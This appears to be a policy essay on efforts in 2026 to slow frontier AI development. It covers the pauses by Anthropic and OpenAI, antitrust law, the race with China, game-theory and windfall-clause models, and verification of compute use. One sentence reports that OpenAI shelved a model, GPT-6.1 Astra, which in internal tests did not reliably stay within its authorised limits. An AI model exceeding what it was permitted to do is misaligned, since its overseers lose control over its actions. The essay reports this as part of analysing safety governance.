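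His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk also agreed, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public while research itself was unlikely to slow. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it does little to slow a race in which the developer uses that model to build the next one.

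Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. This is a good argument about faults that customers notice, but it is weaker for an attack on somebody else's computers.

The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

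On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

In thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that it would admit evaluators on its own but would adopt other pacing measures only if they applied across the industry. Eleven days after its listing, the company went a little further by delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

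Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and would extend its pretraining delay if it was dissatisfied in January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as writing that no safety incident had caused the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which responded to failures. But smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that they will make up some of the lost time.

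Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make the next generation more capable. It is trying this alone, but it wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Step | Developer | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training, August | OpenAI | No |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | No |
| Access for outside evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | No |
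| Six-week delay to the next model, November | Anthropic | No |
| 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research | Anthropic | No, but only a trial |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Anthropic | Yes, through a law |
| Shared limit on models' predictive ability | OpenAI | Yes, through an agreement |
| Temporary halt to frontier development | Anthropic | Yes, if others verifiably halt too |

### What the pauses cost

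A six-week delay is significant in this industry, where the median model has held the lead for only about seven weeks. The effect on sales won't appear until the delayed model would otherwise have reached customers. Anthropic released new models in November, so it still had recent ones to sell.

OpenAI may already have lost ground by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The commentator thezvi judged Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI released version 6.2. This is one person's opinion, and OpenAI has published no figures for customers lost to the delay.

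Investors hardly punished either company. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion when it set out its terms for a pause in June, and it raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest share listing on record. Its shares rose on the day it announced the six-week delay. Mynavi News reported that shares in software companies such as Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell instead, because Amodei had also said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

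Investment didn't slow either. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent a record amount on capex between July and September, the same months as OpenAI's first pauses and Amodei's essay. Anthropic also greatly increased its compute commitments that autumn, partly to serve its customers, but the new contracts will make a long slowdown more expensive for the company than it would have been when Amodei asked for one.

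Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts. Its computing bills under them average about $13 billion every six weeks through 2030. But the company can use the same chips to serve customers or do safety research, so a short delay would waste little of that money. It also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Together with the proceeds of the listing, that would cover nearly two years of bills at that rate, even with no revenue.

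Anthropic could therefore wait for months, but a year would be much harder because customers would begin to leave. Its contracts for computers make a long halt dangerous only if rivals keep improving. If everyone stopped, Anthropic's current models would stay competitive, and revenue from them could continue to pay for the computers.

### Why a joint slowdown is hard to arrange

A company that wants to slow down only if its rivals do has to know whether they have. This is hard to tell from their data centres because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also cites the size of the computing infrastructure as an obstacle to monitoring or enforcing a slowdown.

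In November, Pachocki proposed a common score for how well a model predicts text. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that, under his proposal, developers would agree not to pass a set score until they could understand and track their models' behaviour well enough. OpenAI calls the score perplexity, and puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 and its newest models below 0.8. Perplexity can't normally fall below 1, so these figures are probably a related measure of prediction error.

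Such a score is useful because developers can forecast it before a training run, but a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without changing its score. The scores of GPT-4 and the newest models also differ by only a little over 0.1, so rivals would have to test on the same text and trust very small differences. OpenAI hasn't named a first limit, and no other developer has made a binding promise to accept one.

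Any such agreement could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. Existing protection for joint research covers only part of the risk. Six days after Amodei's essay, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged pact to slow development (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*).

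The concern that cooperation would attract regulators predates the lawsuit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes this concern inside the laboratories and quotes a request from Anthropic for official guidance. By autumn 2026, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

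Officials were unenthusiastic about the request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Two former enforcers, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, thought existing law was enough. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

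The sceptics are probably right about sharing safety information. In 2014 the two agencies published guidance that lets competitors exchange details of cyberattacks, and a similar statement could cover dangerous behaviour in AI models. But as Mondaq points out, the 2014 guidance doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Lawyers disagree about that harder case. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end, Clubic reports. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers hurt themselves by asking for a slowdown when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow. Good intentions don't protect an agreement that holds back better products. The European Commission, for example, fined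 carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required.

A developer can legally slow down on its own, so antitrust law can't explain why it doesn't. Antitrust law also allows companies to lobby together for a law that would slow them all.

### Would a slowdown help China?

Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said in November 2025 that China would win the race, partly because American states were writing so many rules. He soon softened the claim. Nvidia sells the chips that both sides want, so a slowdown could hurt its sales.

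Amodei accepts much of the premise. In the second part of his essay, he repeated that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. If those measures work, American developers can slow down and still stay ahead.

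There may be little room to slow down. The best open models, many of them Chinese, have recently trailed the leaders by about four months, according to Epoch AI. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead if China kept moving at full speed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on thezvi, argues that the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and expresses doubt that China would push the frontier far by itself.

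Whether an American slowdown would help Chinese developers catch up depends largely on how they make progress. If they mainly copy published methods and train on American models' outputs, a slowdown would slow them too. If they can advance without a leader to follow, each American delay helps them catch up. Their progress so far fits both possibilities, because they have always had a leader to learn from.

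Chip controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. So the controls that make a slowdown acceptable in Washington give Beijing a reason to refuse one. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't commit either of them to slowing down.

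Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when two rival states would both choose to pause. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe costs C, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Take a simple case in which the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If the rival pauses, the two choices are worth:

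Pause: 0.5

Race: 0.85 − 0.15C

If the rival also pauses, pausing is better when C is above about 2.3, meaning catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. But if the rival races, racing is better whatever C is, because pausing only guarantees defeat. Above that threshold, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other. If the loser still gets 30% of the prize, the threshold falls to about 1.3.

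Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a joint pause more likely. Nobody knows how bad either government thinks losing control would be, and Trump's remark suggests he thinks mostly about the value of winning. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

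### Would it create a cartel?

Clubic reports that David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said their request for an antitrust exemption was a pretext for building a cartel. Huang had also said in January that chief executives who ask for AI regulation are speaking for their own companies.

In the Tullock contest, an economic model of rivals spending to win a prize, firms that all cut their spending together each expect to gain more. An agreement that made AI safer could therefore also make its members richer, at the expense of customers and newcomers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but objects to trusting Amodei with so much power, pointing out that his company was leading the race when he asked everyone to slow down.

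In a post reproduced by The Code, Amodei replies that Anthropic designs its proposals to burden the leading companies and favour smaller competitors. The June proposal fits that description. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

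The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* still predicts that such rules will strangle new companies, an objection that the thresholds weaken but don't remove. The cartel charge is much stronger against a private agreement in which the leading companies choose the pace and decide who may join than against a law under which a public agency sets the pace.

### What could change the incentives

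If outside evaluators can confirm that a company has stopped a training run, its competitors have less reason to suspect that it is still training in secret. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can find things that developers miss. But thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

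Independence is another problem. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and that METR has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Amodei cites the supervisors that regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Those supervisors work for the government, and even that isn't always enough. American supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but didn't make it fix them in time. Evaluators who can't block anything are likely to do worse.

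Verifying how companies use their compute would make it harder to race in secret. Counting chips isn't enough, because 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second reach the 10^25-operation threshold in about a month, and Amazon installs that many in less than two days. Larger training runs are harder to hide, but inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. No country has tested such a system across an industry. Amodei supports a chip-security bill that would make exported chips easier to locate, which would help enforce export controls but wouldn't show whether a known data centre was training a new model.

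Binding rules change what a company gains by ignoring a slowdown, because they also apply to companies that don't want to slow down. If each generation of AI needs the previous one's help, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would limit recursive self-improvement to four to six generations a year, however quickly the models do the research. Anthropic's 14-day trial would allow 26. Developers could keep using older models during the wait, so the real limit would be looser.

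Governments can enforce rules on releases, as Anthropic's forced withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. Rules on training and internal use are harder to enforce because outsiders see less of either. thezvi worries that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. An American law would also leave the rivalry with China in place. Some lawmakers think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

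A windfall clause, the pledge to give away enormous profits that Bova and colleagues study, changes the prize itself. In their model, it lowers the enmity between competitors to:

new enmity = e(1 − t) / (1 − tw)

Here e is the original enmity, t is the share given away, and w measures how much the companies dislike where the money goes, from 0 for a cause they value as much as their own profit to 1 for one they consider worthless. Suppose the leader's capability lead is 0.2, enmity is 1 and w is 0.2. Without a pledge, the risk of disaster is 80%. If everyone pledges half the prize, enmity falls to about 0.56 and the risk to 64%. If everyone pledges 90%, the leader has no reason to cut safety.

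Each company could sign a windfall clause on condition that all the others did, so none would have to give up its profits alone. But the evidence for this is entirely theoretical, and payment would come due just when the winner was powerful enough to resist paying. Anthropic's employees have pledged some of their shares to charity, but other shareholders would still gain just as much from winning. OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns was closer to a windfall clause, but OpenAI gave it up.
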